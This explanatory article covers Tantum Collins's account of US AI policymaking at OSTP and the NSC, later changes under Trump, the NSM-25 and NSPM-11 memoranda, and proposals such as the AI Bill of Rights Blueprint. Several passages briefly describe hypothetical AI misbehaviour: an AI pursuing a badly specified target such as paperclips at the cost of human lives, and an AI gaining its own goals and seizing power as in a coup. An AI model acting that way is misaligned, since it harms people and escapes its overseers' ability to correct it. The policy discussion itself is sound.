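# Tantum Collins on making AI policy inside the White House

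## Who Tantum Collins is and how the White House makes AI policy

Tantum "Teddy" Collins is a researcher and former White House official who worked on artificial intelligence (AI) policy under President Biden. He worked first at the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president on science and technology, and later at the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign, defence and intelligence policy for the president. Between the two jobs, he talked for three hours with Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, about how the US government deals with AI. The interview came out on 12 October 2023 as *Tantum Collins on what he's learned as an AI policy insider* (Wiblin and Harris, 2023). Wiblin told listeners that he tends not to interview people in policy jobs because even those who know interesting things usually can't share them.

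Almost every part of the US government has a stake in AI policy, because AI affects weapons, hospitals, immigration, science funding and consumer products. There is no separate department for AI. White House staff propose policies and try to get the departments to agree on them, the departments and agencies carry them out, and Congress passes laws and sets budgets.

### An insider between two jobs

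Collins's early work was about organisations. He co-wrote *Team of Teams* with the retired general Stanley McChrystal, a bestseller about how American commanders reorganised their special operations forces while fighting Al Qaeda in Iraq. He had studied global affairs at Yale, international relations at Cambridge and philosophy of science at the London School of Economics, according to *Tantum Collins*, a biography from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), the Georgetown think tank where he was a fellow.

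Collins spent five and a half years at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. He knew almost nothing about AI when he arrived, but by the end he led the Meta-Research team, which applied machine learning to running the laboratory. A colleague on the team built a tool that compared new papers with people's current projects and suggested who should read what. Another tool paired researchers for lunch. Collins also researched Chinese AI at DeepMind, as he later did in government.

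In 2021 Collins moved to OSTP, where he spent about a year as Assistant Director for Technology Strategy and oversaw issues related to AI and national security, according to *Tantum Collins*, a profile by GovAI, a research group with which he was affiliated. He left in 2022 and had tentatively accepted an academic fellowship to study whether machine learning could make governments more democratic when the White House persuaded him to come back. From 2023 to 2025 he handled AI at the NSC, where he helped write Biden's 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI (NSM-25). His title there was Director for Technology and National Security, and he now runs an AI research startup, according to *Tantum Collins*, an author page by his publisher, Penguin Random House.

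The interview was recorded about three months before it was published. Wiblin mentions that OpenAI had promised "a few days ago" to spend 20% of its computing power on research into aligning superintelligent systems, and OpenAI made that promise in early July 2023. At the time, ChatGPT was less than a year old, Biden had not yet signed his executive order on AI, and the British government's AI safety summit was four months away.

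Collins hedged often, and joked that disclaimers made up a quarter of what he said. He spoke as a private citizen who had not yet started the new job, and since leaving OSTP he had known only what was public. He said his view of government came from "the sliver of things that I've seen". He had given no congressional briefings and knew almost nothing about Congress beyond the news. He had done no direct work on the legal powers that officials might use in an AI emergency. He was also about to rejoin the people he was describing, which gave him a reason to be tactful. His account is therefore most useful on how White House staff deal with each other and with the agencies, which he saw firsthand.

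Much of the conversation is about which dangers officials take seriously. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for a bad purpose, such as making a biological weapon. Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system pursues and those its makers or users intended. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe, which either misuse or misalignment might in principle cause.

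### Who does what

Wiblin suspected that nobody in the US government had to think about the consequences of AI as a whole. Collins agreed, saying that AI in its current form was new to government and too general for the categories officials used to organise their work. The government had also played little part in the past decade of machine learning, so no part of it was the obvious one to handle the subject.

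Several teams at OSTP worked on AI. One small group dealt only with AI. The national security team, which included Collins, also handled a lot of AI work. The science and society team produced the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding list of protections that people should expect from automated systems. The teams often worked together but had somewhat different priorities.

The NSC had its own technology team. Collins said OSTP staff had historically done longer-range work, such as planning how the government should fund research into cures for a given disease. NSC staff worked more closely with senior leaders, which gave them more immediate influence but made their work more reactive and left less room for long-run thinking. He called these "huge generalisations" and described his own days at OSTP as very operational.

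Outside the White House, each department and agency has "equities" in AI, Washington's term for a recognised stake that earns an office a place in the discussion. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, writes technical standards. Collins loosely called this regulatory work, though he said elsewhere in the interview that much of NIST's guidance is not binding. The National Science Foundation funds research, and the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies run their own AI projects. Congress had put AI provisions into some enormous bills, and Collins believed that both chambers had set up AI groups, though he was unsure what they were doing.

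The Department of Energy surprised Collins most. It runs the national laboratories and is in charge of much of the country's nuclear development and security, so it has a very large budget and considerable authority on national security. Before he joined the government, he assumed that its people "do wind farms and things". A company or researcher who wanted to talk to the government about dangerous AI capabilities could easily overlook the department.

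### What gets in the way

Names can mislead at lower levels too. Collins found that some groups with dull or random names were very powerful, while others had far less influence than their titles implied. A newcomer who uses the titles on an organisation chart to work out which division handles an issue can therefore get it wrong. Collins didn't name any of these groups, so the evidence is his own account and the example of the Energy Department.

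The information that would correct the chart is mostly in people's heads. When Collins started at Google, he found a great many written guides, videos and slides covering everything from the buildings to each team's duties. At the White House he had to learn such things in one-to-one conversations over coffee, usually after somebody had made the right introduction. Even to use the office printer, people needed a colleague to explain it or someone to find a half-outdated PDF in a five-year-old email. Collins thought that fear of leaks justified a little of this. He blamed the rest on old-fashioned habits and self-interest, since officials who know "how the building works" can use that knowledge to their advantage.

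Collins found that governments are remarkably illegible from the outside. He noted the irony of this for readers of James C. Scott, the political scientist who wrote about how governments try to make societies legible to themselves.

White House staff typically stay for 12 to 24 months, according to Collins, and they take their unwritten knowledge with them when they leave. Some leave because of elections, and others because they are on detail, meaning that a department has lent them to the White House for a fixed term. Collins stayed for 12 months, and by the end a significant share of the people he had met on arrival were gone. These short-term staff work alongside civil servants who might join the State Department straight from university and stay until they retire. Wiblin said that a permanent official who dislikes a plan can wait for its author to leave. Collins gave no example of this,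 but he thought that mixing short-term and permanent staff caused miscommunication. Someone with a year in the job who needs the first months to learn whom to ask has perhaps eight months left to get anything done.

Security clearances then determine who hears the discussion. Collins did not think many decisions require classified information. But almost all of the most senior decision-makers hold clearances and want to be as well informed as possible, so their staff put classified reporting into the briefings and meetings closest to the decision, whether or not the decision depends on it. Advisers without a clearance cannot attend, however expert they are.

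Getting a security clearance is slow for anyone with many ties abroad. Applicants list their foreign contacts and travel, then sit for interviews. Collins recommended paying a lawyer for an hour, because listing too many contacts creates needless work and listing too few breaks the law. He also suspected that the incentives are lopsided, though he said he had never seen the process from the inside. Investigators look terrible if they approve one spy, but nobody blames them for turning away fifty experts on Chinese politics. If he is right, these incentives most affect people whom AI policy badly needs, such as those who have lived in China or worked in laboratories with an international staff.

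### Too few people who know both worlds

The government was also short of people who understood AI. Collins spoke of a "real dearth" of candidates with technical expertise, or even good social ties to the AI world, who wanted to do policy work. He thought the problem was worse in the United States than in Britain, partly because of geography. In London the technology companies and the ministries are a Tube ride apart, whereas San Francisco and Washington are on opposite coasts and people in each talk differently. He admired CSET for working against this. A few years earlier, he said, most Washington think tanks could write plenty about missiles but very little that showed a deep understanding of the semiconductor supply chain.

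Wiblin doubted that more recruiting would solve it, since many people who thrive in an AI lab would be miserable in a government office. Collins agreed that the two kinds of work suit different temperaments, but he thought more people had ruled themselves out than needed to.

Collins advised technologists to find someone with a similar background who already does the job and ask what an ordinary day is like. He said those who love theoretical discussions in computer science and hate getting officials to agree should probably stay where they are. Others can enter through a programme such as the Horizon Fellowship, which gives people from mainly scientific fields a long orientation and then matches them with government offices and think tanks. A first job that brings a security clearance is worth having, because later employers don't have to wait for one. He also wanted someone to write down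 how to get things done in Washington, much like the blog posts that had taught him machine learning.

Collins asked whether policy people who want to join AI companies will really study the technology. He meant learning enough, without necessarily getting a doctorate, to read the abstracts from a major machine-learning conference and tell important advances from trivial ones. That is much harder than explaining ChatGPT at the level of a magazine article. Some people do well in company policy jobs without this knowledge, but Collins remembered feeling alienated at DeepMind before he could follow the lunch conversations.

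### The same office under Trump

Dean Ball joined OSTP in 2025, under the second Trump administration, and spent four months there as senior policy adviser for AI and emerging technology. He was the main author of the administration's AI Action Plan, a strategy with more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies. Soon after leaving, he described the job in *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview with Statecraft, a newsletter on how government works.

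Ball was blunter than Collins about the office's weakness. He said that OSTP has "no formal power", that its staff control no budget and no important choke point in policymaking, and that in most administrations it is the "little brother" of the NSC. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean W. Ball on America's AI Action Plan*, a podcast interview, he traced some of this to the office's legal form. Congress created OSTP by statute and gives it a small budget that hardly grows, so many of its staff are on loan from other agencies, universities or nonprofits. They eventually return to those employers, which helps to explain the turnover that Collins saw. Ball waited several months while officials looked for an administrative route to hire him.

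Ball had expected rank to matter, but found that nobody cared about titles below the most senior level. In principle, almost any office could claim a stake in a subject as wide as AI. In practice, people got into meetings because others expected them to say something useful quickly. Ball estimated that the chief of staff looks about ten days ahead. He asked former OSTP staff from every administration since Clinton's second term how they had managed to have influence, and on one insider's advice he visited the agencies.

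Ball's greatest asset was control of the draft. Officials say that whoever writes a document "holds the pen". Agencies send in comments, some of which contradict each other, and the person with the pen has to decide which to accept. Ball strengthened this position by dividing the plan by objective and sending each agency only the parts that concerned it, which produced roughly 20 to 40 small negotiations in parallel. He also had AI models simulate the agencies' likely objections so he could prepare for them. The text was about three-quarters final by late April. He spent the next two and a half months working with his counterparts on the wording and on winning over agency leaders, who saw the complete document only at the last minute.

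The plan could only recommend actions. Ball relied on deadlines and public events to get such recommendations carried out, since no agency wants the president to announce something that is not ready. If an agency still stalls, someone has to call the chief of staff.

Collins and Ball served presidents who agreed on little, but they describe the White House in much the same way. Both say that titles are a poor guide to power and that the useful knowledge comes from talking to people. Both also noticed that secrecy keeps experts out, though Ball saw it as more deliberate. Collins said that classified material ends up in meetings because senior officials like to be well informed. Ball said that officials sometimes classify a discussion as top secret specifically to limit who can take part. They then hold it in a secure room, which excludes any agency without one. He was not sure that the National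 Science Foundation had such a room.

Collins counted turnover from short tenures among the obstacles. Ball thought it could be healthy, because a person can do the task that suits him and leave before he becomes a bottleneck himself. Ball judged that he was good at ideas and communication and that somebody with old friends in the agencies would be better at implementation. His argument is fair for someone who writes plans but weaker as a way of running an office, because the successor has to carry out a plan without having made the bargains behind it.

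Ball also liked small staffs. Former employees had told him that OSTP had about 150 people under Biden, compared with 25 or 30 when he left. He argued that the smaller office had done considerably more, partly because fewer teams meant fewer turf wars. But he was judging his own recent work and offered no measure of output. He also conceded that OSTP would need more people to see the plan carried out.

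Collins described OSTP as the home of longer-range thinking, though he found his own days there very operational. Ball found no time to think at all, with foreign delegations due in three days and dozens of unread messages at any moment, and he advised newcomers to arrive with their policies already worked out. The two accounts of where ideas come from therefore differ less than they seem to. Ball's has the clearer lesson for outsiders, which is that nobody inside is likely to finish a half-formed proposal.

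### The two offices in 2026

Collins's description of how the White House makes AI policy started to go out of date within two years. In late May 2025 Marco Rubio, who was running both the NSC and the State Department, reorganised the council, and much of its technology work moved to OSTP. Ball, who inherited anything "vaguely AI-related", thought the change made OSTP stronger inside the White House and weaker outside it. Cabinet secretaries find it hard to resist when all of the president's senior assistants want the same thing, and with the NSC no longer taking part, OSTP had lost its strongest ally in disputes with them.

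In September 2026 President Trump formally appointed Rubio permanent national security adviser, making him the second person, after Henry Kissinger, to hold that post while leading the State Department, Martinez (2026) reported in *Marco Rubio Appointed as Trump's Permanent National Security Advisor*. The dual role fits poorly with the NSC's purpose, because the official who should mediate disputes between departments also leads one of them. Earlier, in June, the White House moved to replace the council's Europe chief as part of a wider shake-up that some sources expected to tighten Rubio's daily control, according to Geo News' *White House to replace National Security Council's Europe chief amid broader shake-up* (2026). By August the deputy national security adviser, Andy Baker, was also leaving, Slattery (2026) reported in *White House national security official to depart administration*.

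OSTP looks much like the science office that Collins described. Its director, Michael Kratsios, told a House committee in July 2026 that more than 15 agencies had committed over $5 billion to AI-driven research under the Genesis Mission programme, according to ChinaTechNews's *US pushes AI science race against China* (2026). The money belongs to the agencies, which fits Ball's point about budgets. Kovac (2026) noted in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027.

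Neither office has had clear charge of AI policy. For eight months Susie Wiles, then the White House chief of staff, directed the various departments and agencies, according to The Information's *White House Moves to Fill 'Void' on AI and Cyber Policy*. On 5 October 2026 the AI portfolio went to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whose new duties include broad domestic technology and economic policy, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*.

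Turnover has continued. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who shaped the AI Action Plan, announced in June that he would leave to start an outside policy institution (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). In July Chris Fall resigned as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body (Benedict Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). He had served three months, far less than the 12 to 24 months that Tantum Collins considered short. In late November, *Trump's cyber leadership shake-up comes at a critical moment* (Sabin, 2026) described a shake-up among the administration's top cybersecurity officials as AI-powered threats were growing.

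## Presenting AI risk as a national security problem

White House staff are busy and stay only a short time, so anyone warning them of a new danger has to explain it quickly. In the 2023 interview by Wiblin and Harris, Collins advised describing AI risk in terms of dangers that officials already track, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. He thought officials would now listen to experts who did this.

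### Why officials took misuse seriously first

The US government has spent decades trying to work out which foreign states can make chemical and biological weapons and which want to. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, it also invested heavily in tracking terrorist groups, and the Covid-19 pandemic made officials more alert to outbreaks. An expert who asks whether terrorists could use an AI model to kill a great many people is therefore raising a familiar question that some office is already responsible for answering. Collins said that AI was now a top concern for almost everyone who worked on such threats.

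He didn't think these officials had adopted the outlook of people who worry about extinction. Nobody in the White House was rigorously ranking risks by how large, neglected and solvable they were. Many people whose work made a catastrophe less likely would not have described their work that way.

Misalignment was harder to present as a national security problem because it involves no enemy whose plans an intelligence agency can study, and because warnings that an AI system might form its own goals and seize power sounded like science fiction. Collins said opinion had shifted a good deal in two years, but officials still took people less seriously if they talked this way. Some officials worried about alignment in general, but many times more worried about particular failures, such as a model that turned out racist against its makers' wishes.

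Jake Sullivan, who ran the NSC as Biden's national security adviser while Collins worked there, thought similarly. In a 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he sorted AI's effects into security, economics, society and existential questions, and called the existential ones "too imponderable at the moment". He said he took them seriously but felt better equipped to deal with cyberattacks. He expected that work on concrete risks would prepare the government for the stranger ones. His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, replied that this depends on how much time there is.

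### Paperclips as a management problem

Collins thought the paperclip thought experiment was the story most likely to fail in Washington. In it, somebody tells a very capable AI system to make as many paperclips as possible, and it kills everyone to make more. Collins said a policymaker unfamiliar with the AI safety world would probably not take this very seriously.

He suggested that the same worry could be described as a principal-agent problem, in which one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. The principal cannot spell out everything it wants, so it sets a measurable target, and the agent pursues that target. Collins gave the example of a manager who wants useful reports but rewards staff for the number they write, which gives them a reason to write a lot of poor ones. He linked this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being reliable once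 people treat it as a target.

In the paperclip story, the factory's owner is the principal, the AI system is the agent, and the number of paperclips is the incomplete target. The owner also wanted people to stay alive but left that out of the instructions. Told this way, the story doesn't depend on a malicious machine, and most officials have dealt with a similar problem in a contractor who met every target but didn't do what was wanted.

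An expert who compares misalignment only to badly managed staff makes it sound familiar, but also easy to fix. A manager can read the reports, change the incentive or fire the staff, whereas people who fear misalignment are thinking of an agent that nobody can correct any more. Wiblin's comparison to a military coup includes this fear, because an army that has all the weapons and disagrees with the government can simply take over. Collins thought the analogy was reasonable.

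### Selling safety as a contest with China

Collins advised technical experts to read political news and policy documents until they knew how officials describe things. He also advised them to use less jargon and philosophical abstraction, and to connect each point to something concrete and to an incentive the listener already has. He thought language models could help, for instance by explaining an AI concept to a lawyer.

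Collins's example of such an incentive was rivalry with China. If officials were going to see AI as a contest anyway, an expert could tell them that leading in AI safety would bring the country scientific prestige and a reputation for reliable products. An idea that a policymaker might otherwise dismiss as techno-utopian could get more attention "if you are willing to cheapen yourself a little bit". He called this a sliding scale and warned against taking it too far, but gave no rule for where to stop.

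Presenting AI risk as a national security problem could lead officials to focus on competing with China and neglect safety. Someone who wants to beat China has a reason to fund safety research, but also a reason to skip any test that takes time. Collins's own view of China was much more complicated than the argument used to persuade officials.

### What Collins thought about China

When Wiblin asked whether the United States was in an AI arms race with China, Collins said the answer depended partly on definitions. The two countries led the world in AI, and people in both argued that slowing down would mean losing. But private labs and universities did most of the work and shared much of it openly, and most Western labs worried more about each other than about Chinese ones. American and Chinese researchers also collaborated on more AI research than researchers from any other two countries.

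Collins was wary of claims that the United States was far ahead of China in AI. China published more AI papers and had recently overtaken the United States even among the most-cited 1%. Western labs led in large language models, but he thought Chinese labs could catch up quickly because so much research was open and progress had come to depend more on engineering, for which they had plenty of staff.

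Collins rejected the idea that China can copy but not innovate. He cited the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that China is now relatively better at inventing things than at spreading them through its economy. Collins added that Chinese companies competed fiercely with one another and did not simply take orders from the government, and that some people in China worried about AI safety. He called Western reporting on the country's social credit system "almost total nonsense", but he was wary of the Chinese state, which had for years budgeted more for internal security than for defence.

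The United States had restricted China's access to advanced chips and to the machines that make them. Collins had once expected the lead in chips to be very difficult to defend. He changed his mind as he learned how much precision the machines need and how few countries, most of them American allies, supply the parts. Still, a country with worse chips can run them for longer and pay for the extra electricity. The higher cost may discourage a rival, but a large government can afford it if it cares enough. When the United States restricted sales of Intel's Xeon chips to hold back Chinese supercomputers, China built a comparable machine with its own chips.

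These judgements have mostly held up. In July 2025 Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, cited the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi as fast followers of American ones in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a podcast episode that Collins co-hosted. That summer Labenz told Sullivan that supporters of chip controls had lowered their aims, from denying China cutting-edge military uses, to stopping it from building frontier models, to mainly ensuring that America could run many more AI agents than China. Collins's account of chips fits this change, because controls that raise costs limit the amount of computing a country can do more than the kind. Sullivan still believed that the controls gave America a distinct advantage at the frontier.

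The point that AI labs and the government had little to do with each other has become outdated fastest, partly because Collins helped to change that.

### The 2024 memorandum

The best test of the security approach is NSM-25, the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024). In it, Biden told agencies to keep the country ahead in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security and to promote international rules.

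The orders on safety testing closely follow the list of threats that officials already tracked:

- The AI Safety Institute, a part of NIST since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, became the main contact for AI companies. It had 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.
- The National Security Agency had 120 days to develop classified tests of whether models could assist cyberattacks.
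- The Department of Energy was to develop tests for nuclear and radiological risks, and to complete a first evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model.
- Energy, Homeland Security and the institute had 210 days to plan classified tests for chemical and biological threats.

Misalignment was also covered, under other names. The institute's tests were to cover whether models could "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", and Biden's definition of AI safety includes accidents and unintended behaviour. In commentary published by the think tank CNAS (2024), Paul Scharre thought it significant that the memorandum acknowledged that AI could cause harm without malicious intent. He noted that much of the rest of the memorandum was about the risk of falling behind and the need to adopt AI faster.

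To speed up adoption, Biden ordered agencies to make it easier to hire AI experts and buy AI systems, to share computing power, and to approve systems for secret work more quickly. In *Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, a speech at the National War College, Sullivan (2024) argued that safety standards would also speed up adoption, because people are slow to use systems they do not trust. He compared these standards to the ones that had allowed trains to run faster. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* added that clear rules reassure officials who would otherwise avoid AI for fear of breaking a regulation they did not know about. Collins had recommended this kind of pitch, and it is plausible, though Sullivan's main evidence was the railway analogy.

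ChinaTalk credits Collins with "helping to write" the memorandum but does not attribute any passage to him. In 2023 he warned policymakers not to treat language models as the whole of AI, because research methods change quickly. The memorandum similarly refers to the "current paradigm" and allows for different ones later, though other officials may well have had the same thought.

Collins said that "a huge piece" of his job had been to explain Silicon Valley's language to national security officials and theirs to Silicon Valley. Defence and intelligence officials readily agreed that AI would be a very big deal, but then they would name some well-defined process that it might speed up by 30% in the next 18 months. This suggests a weakness in the approach that he hadn't raised in 2023, which is that officials who hear about AI in familiar terms may expect only as much change as they are used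 to. He called the memorandum the first of the "baby steps" that the government needed to take.

### What Trump kept and dropped

NSM-25 outlasted several of Biden's other AI policies. Trump left it in force for more than 16 months, then replaced it on 5 June 2026 with the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026).

| Subject | NSM-25 (Biden, 2024) | NSPM-11 (Trump, 2026) |
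|---|---|---|
| Adoption of AI | Faster hiring, buying and approval | Same aim, with quick access to the newest models from several suppliers |
| Tests of companies' models for public dangers | Voluntary tests led by a civilian institute, plus classified tests | None in the public text |
| Tests of the government's own systems | Left to each agency under a shared framework | Standard methods from the Pentagon and intelligence agencies |
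| Control over suppliers | Easier entry for new companies | No supplier may be able to disable a system; agencies must end contracts with repeat offenders against the policy |
| Theft by foreign states | A priority for intelligence agencies | Security partnerships with AI companies |
| Foreign experts | Faster visas | None in the public text |

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, compared Trump's document with Biden's alongside a former NSA official and saw "more continuity than change" (Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*). Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) instead described a decisive shift from caution to speed. Horowitz is right about adoption, which Biden had also wanted to accelerate. But Trump's public text leaves out the tests for weapons and cyber risks, which were the security approach's biggest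 achievement for safety.

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official, wrote that the new approach "brings testing in-house", which blurs the distinction between two kinds of testing. Biden had the AI Safety Institute test whether companies' models could endanger the public, while agencies judged whether a system was fit for their own use. Trump's memorandum covers only the government's use. His administration addressed public dangers separately in the same week, when it said it would ask developers to submit their most powerful models for voluntary security testing before release, according to Washinmura's *White House to Accelerate AI for National Security* (2026), which cites Reuters. Trump also ordered a classified annex, which may cover more.

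Trump kept something close to alignment. He requires systems to be "steerable", so that people can shape their internal behaviour towards given objectives, and "controllable", so that people can monitor and correct them. He also told agencies to prioritise research on both. This is again the principal-agent problem, with the military chain of command as the principal. But a system that reliably obeys its commander is safe for everybody else only if the commander's orders are safe.

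Campaign groups disagreed about the memorandum. Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed it in Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. But the privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismissed its promises on civil liberties as lip service.

### Secrecy, large companies and the quarrel with AI ethics

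Security officials are more secretive than AI researchers. At DeepMind, Collins's colleagues wanted to publish and share their work, but in government, he said, "the cooler your work is, the less you can tell people about it". He agreed with Wiblin that a foreign state might steal a powerful model, which is a reason for secrecy. But secrecy also shuts out independent researchers who might find faults in the models or the policy.

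The security approach also tends to favour a few large companies. People who are very worried about extinction would rather have a few developers working closely with the government, while people who worry less about extinction and more about keeping science and society open want small companies and outside researchers to have access to the best models. Collins saw this as a real conflict between those focused on existential risk and the AI ethics community, which mainly worries about present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

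Wiblin did not see why the two groups should quarrel, since neither is angry with cancer researchers for working on a different problem. Collins agreed that most of the fighting was counterproductive and attributed some of it to competition for money and attention. He also blamed a "totalising" attitude among some people worried about extinction, who run hypothetical numbers and conclude that nothing else matters. He offered these thoughts with low confidence and urged listeners to take the ethics community's arguments seriously.

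Wiblin thought the trade-off depended largely on the probability of extinction. If it is 1 in 10,000, it makes sense to put openness and competition first, but if it is 1 in 2, they seem minor. Collins compared this to the American argument over guns, which people frame as liberty against security, although almost nobody wants to allow private hydrogen bombs or ban kitchen knives. But there is plenty of data on gun deaths and none on human extinction. Wiblin mentioned a project in which skilled forecasters and experts discussed the risk at length without their estimates converging. Collins hoped that agreed safety benchmarks might help.

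Collins also had a historical reason for caution. People have often believed they were inventing the most important thing ever, and he said the world would probably be much worse if society had put its other values aside each time.

Both presidents made some allowance for smaller organizations. Biden offered computing resources to universities and nonprofits, and Trump asked for suppliers "large and small". Even so, CSIS noted that NSM-25 focuses on frontier models, which few companies can build. DefenseScoop's *America goes all-in on Big AI* argued that security leaders had adopted the big technology companies' agenda for beating China and might regret it.

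Working closely with the government also has a downside for the companies. In the 2025 podcast, Collins asked Danzig whether companies with ethical concerns could use their leverage to set conditions before working with security agencies. Danzig thought close collaboration would help them do so. Eleven months later, Trump ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against his policy, an order that Nguyen and Horowitz connect to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic.

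### Agreement on China and party politics

Wiblin expected AI to become a partisan issue but had no idea which party would take which side. Collins also feared that it would become partisan, since even vaccines had. He saw one "somewhat depressing" reason for hope in that competition with China was one of the few subjects the parties agreed on.

For a while this guess looked right. In 2024 Sullivan reported "strong bipartisan signals" from Congress about funding the work in NSM-25. The following summer he told The Cognitive Revolution that Trump's AI Action Plan reflected a bipartisan consensus on several critical points. He praised its treatment of biological risk, which revived a Biden proposal to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

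Yet Sullivan's main complaint was also about China. The plan called for denying China advanced computing power, but the administration was letting Nvidia sell H20 chips there. Politicians can agree that China is the rival and still disagree about whether to sell it chips. By June 2026 the White House was blaming "previous administrations" for "undue bureaucracy". Horowitz saw "growing heat" around AI in politics and a breakdown of trust between the White House and Congress. These are the views of officials and analysts, so they are weak evidence of how voters divide.

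Collins had already described how an idea can stall even when both parties like it, using the example of high-skilled immigration. He believed both parties supported it, but each used it as a bargaining chip for other immigration policies it wanted. Biden's memorandum made the entry of foreign AI experts a national security priority, but Trump's public text does not mention it.

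## Why widely supported proposals stayed voluntary or stalled

Wiblin asked Collins what might appeal to all of three groups: people worried about extinction, about consumer protection and about national security. High-skilled immigration was one of several policies that Collins called a "no-brainer", or close to one. Wiblin wanted to build coalitions one proposal at a time, by finding something that three groups out of ten want and the other seven don't mind, getting it passed, then moving on to something for the rest.

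Collins offered six ideas in the interview by Wiblin and Harris, with a reason for each:

- AI laboratories and the government should talk more, because they use language so differently.
- Officials should consult the public, because AI will affect almost everyone and even very competent experts shouldn't decide alone.
- The government should pay for research on safety and ethics, because companies have too little incentive to do enough of it.
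- Somebody should set shared tests and standards, because ordinary users can't tell when a system is safe to rely on.
- Researchers should improve privacy-preserving machine learning, which lets them train models on sensitive data without exposing it.
- The United States should admit more skilled workers, because a huge number of capable people want to come and the immigration system keeps them out.

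Few people object to any of these aims, but a policy also needs someone who has the power to enact it and wants it enough to give something up for it.

Collins thought the government could "expand the pie" for safety and ethics research a great deal before it risked spending too much. People who disagreed about priorities might still accept a fair procedure for dividing the money, such as a citizens' assembly. A larger budget divided this way would ease the quarrel between AI's critics, but Congress would still have to find the money, and AI safety competes with everything else it funds.

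Privacy-preserving machine learning faced a mostly technical obstacle, because its methods needed a lot of extra computing power. An open-source group called OpenMined was trying to reduce that requirement. In federated learning, one such method, each hospital trains a copy of a model on its own scans and sends back only the changes to the model, so the scans never leave the building. Collins hoped that such methods would improve tumour detection without requiring patients to hand their records to companies. They might also let an inspector check the size of a training run without learning anything else about the laboratory.

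### Consulting the public

Collins cared most about consultation, and he had been about to spend a year studying it. He compared the number of decisions a government makes with the amount of guidance it gets from voters. Governments now run schools, health care and welfare systems that an eighteenth-century state could not have managed, yet people vote about as often as they did decades or centuries ago. A ballot also carries little information, only one bit when there are two candidates and two bits when there are four.

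AI could widen this gap by helping the state to predict, monitor and control far more than it does now. Collins saw a parallel with AI safety, in that the more capable a system becomes, the more it matters whose goals it serves. He feared that autocracies would gain strength relative to democracies, and that democracies would miss chances to make their institutions more responsive. He did not expect the United States or Britain to become autocracies in the medium term.

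Collins pointed to several experiments. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, had run "alignment assemblies" that asked members of the public which AI risks worried them most. Taiwan had consulted its citizens on how to regulate ride-sharing services such as Uber. Wiblin preferred something like a jury, in which the government would pay 100 or 1,000 randomly chosen people to study AI full time for months or years and question experts from every camp.

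In response to the objection that AI is too technical for a random group of citizens, Collins said that people usually know which future they would prefer but struggle to work out which policies lead there, and that a well-run discussion can help with that. He admitted that goals and policies are hard to separate, since people often can't say whether they want a policy for its own sake or for what they expect it to achieve. Wiblin added that a jury would have to decide despite disagreement among experts, as officials already do.

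*White House Rescinds Biden AI Plan, Unveils Trump’s AI Action Initiatives* (Crouse, 2025) reports a White House statement that Trump's AI Action Plan drew on more than 10,000 public comments. People who answer an open call are self-selected, and many have a commercial interest in the result. Officials can also ignore the comments. In Ball's account of drafting the plan, the people he had to bargain with were in the agencies. Consultation of this kind is easy to support because it takes no authority away from anyone.

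### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

OSTP published the Blueprint in October 2022. It set out five principles:

- Automated systems should be safe and effective.
- They should not discriminate.
- People should have control over data about them.
- People should know when an automated system is being used and understand how it affects them.
- People should be able to opt out, where appropriate, and reach a human who can fix problems.

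An employer that applied these to hiring would test its screening software before using it, check whether it rejects one group more often than another, collect only the data it needs, tell applicants about the software and let them appeal to a person.

Employers did not have to follow the Blueprint's principles. OSTP cannot write regulations, and it stated in the Blueprint that the document was non-binding and was not government policy. To make the principles enforceable, Congress would have had to pass a law, or an agency would have had to use its existing powers.

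Collins liked the Blueprint and expected the country would eventually want to put the Blueprint's aims into law. Many people inside and outside government hoped so too, but he knew others who preferred to leave AI to the market, and he wasn't sure the government had an agreed position. The Blueprint could satisfy both groups as long as nobody tried to enforce it. He also noticed that it dealt almost entirely with present harms and had next to nothing on aligning superintelligent systems. He said the same was true of the European Union's AI Act, which was still a draft at the time. The EU passed the act in 2024, and it is binding.

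The Blueprint disappeared from the White House website in January 2025, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, but each new administration replaces the whole site. More importantly, Trump scrapped Biden-era protections against biased algorithms and ordered a new plan "free from ideological bias", as Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025) reported. He did not need to repeal the Blueprint because it never had legal force.

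Some of the Blueprint's ideas became law in the states. Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* reports that Colorado and Illinois passed laws against algorithmic discrimination in hiring, and attributes the states' activity partly to the lack of federal legislation. *On day one* credits the Blueprint with a "profound influence" on state and local rules. Both explanations could be right, but legislators worried about biased hiring software might well have acted without the Blueprint.

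### A checklist for companies

The AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in January 2023, is voluntary as well. NIST is not a regulator and cannot fine a company for ignoring its advice.

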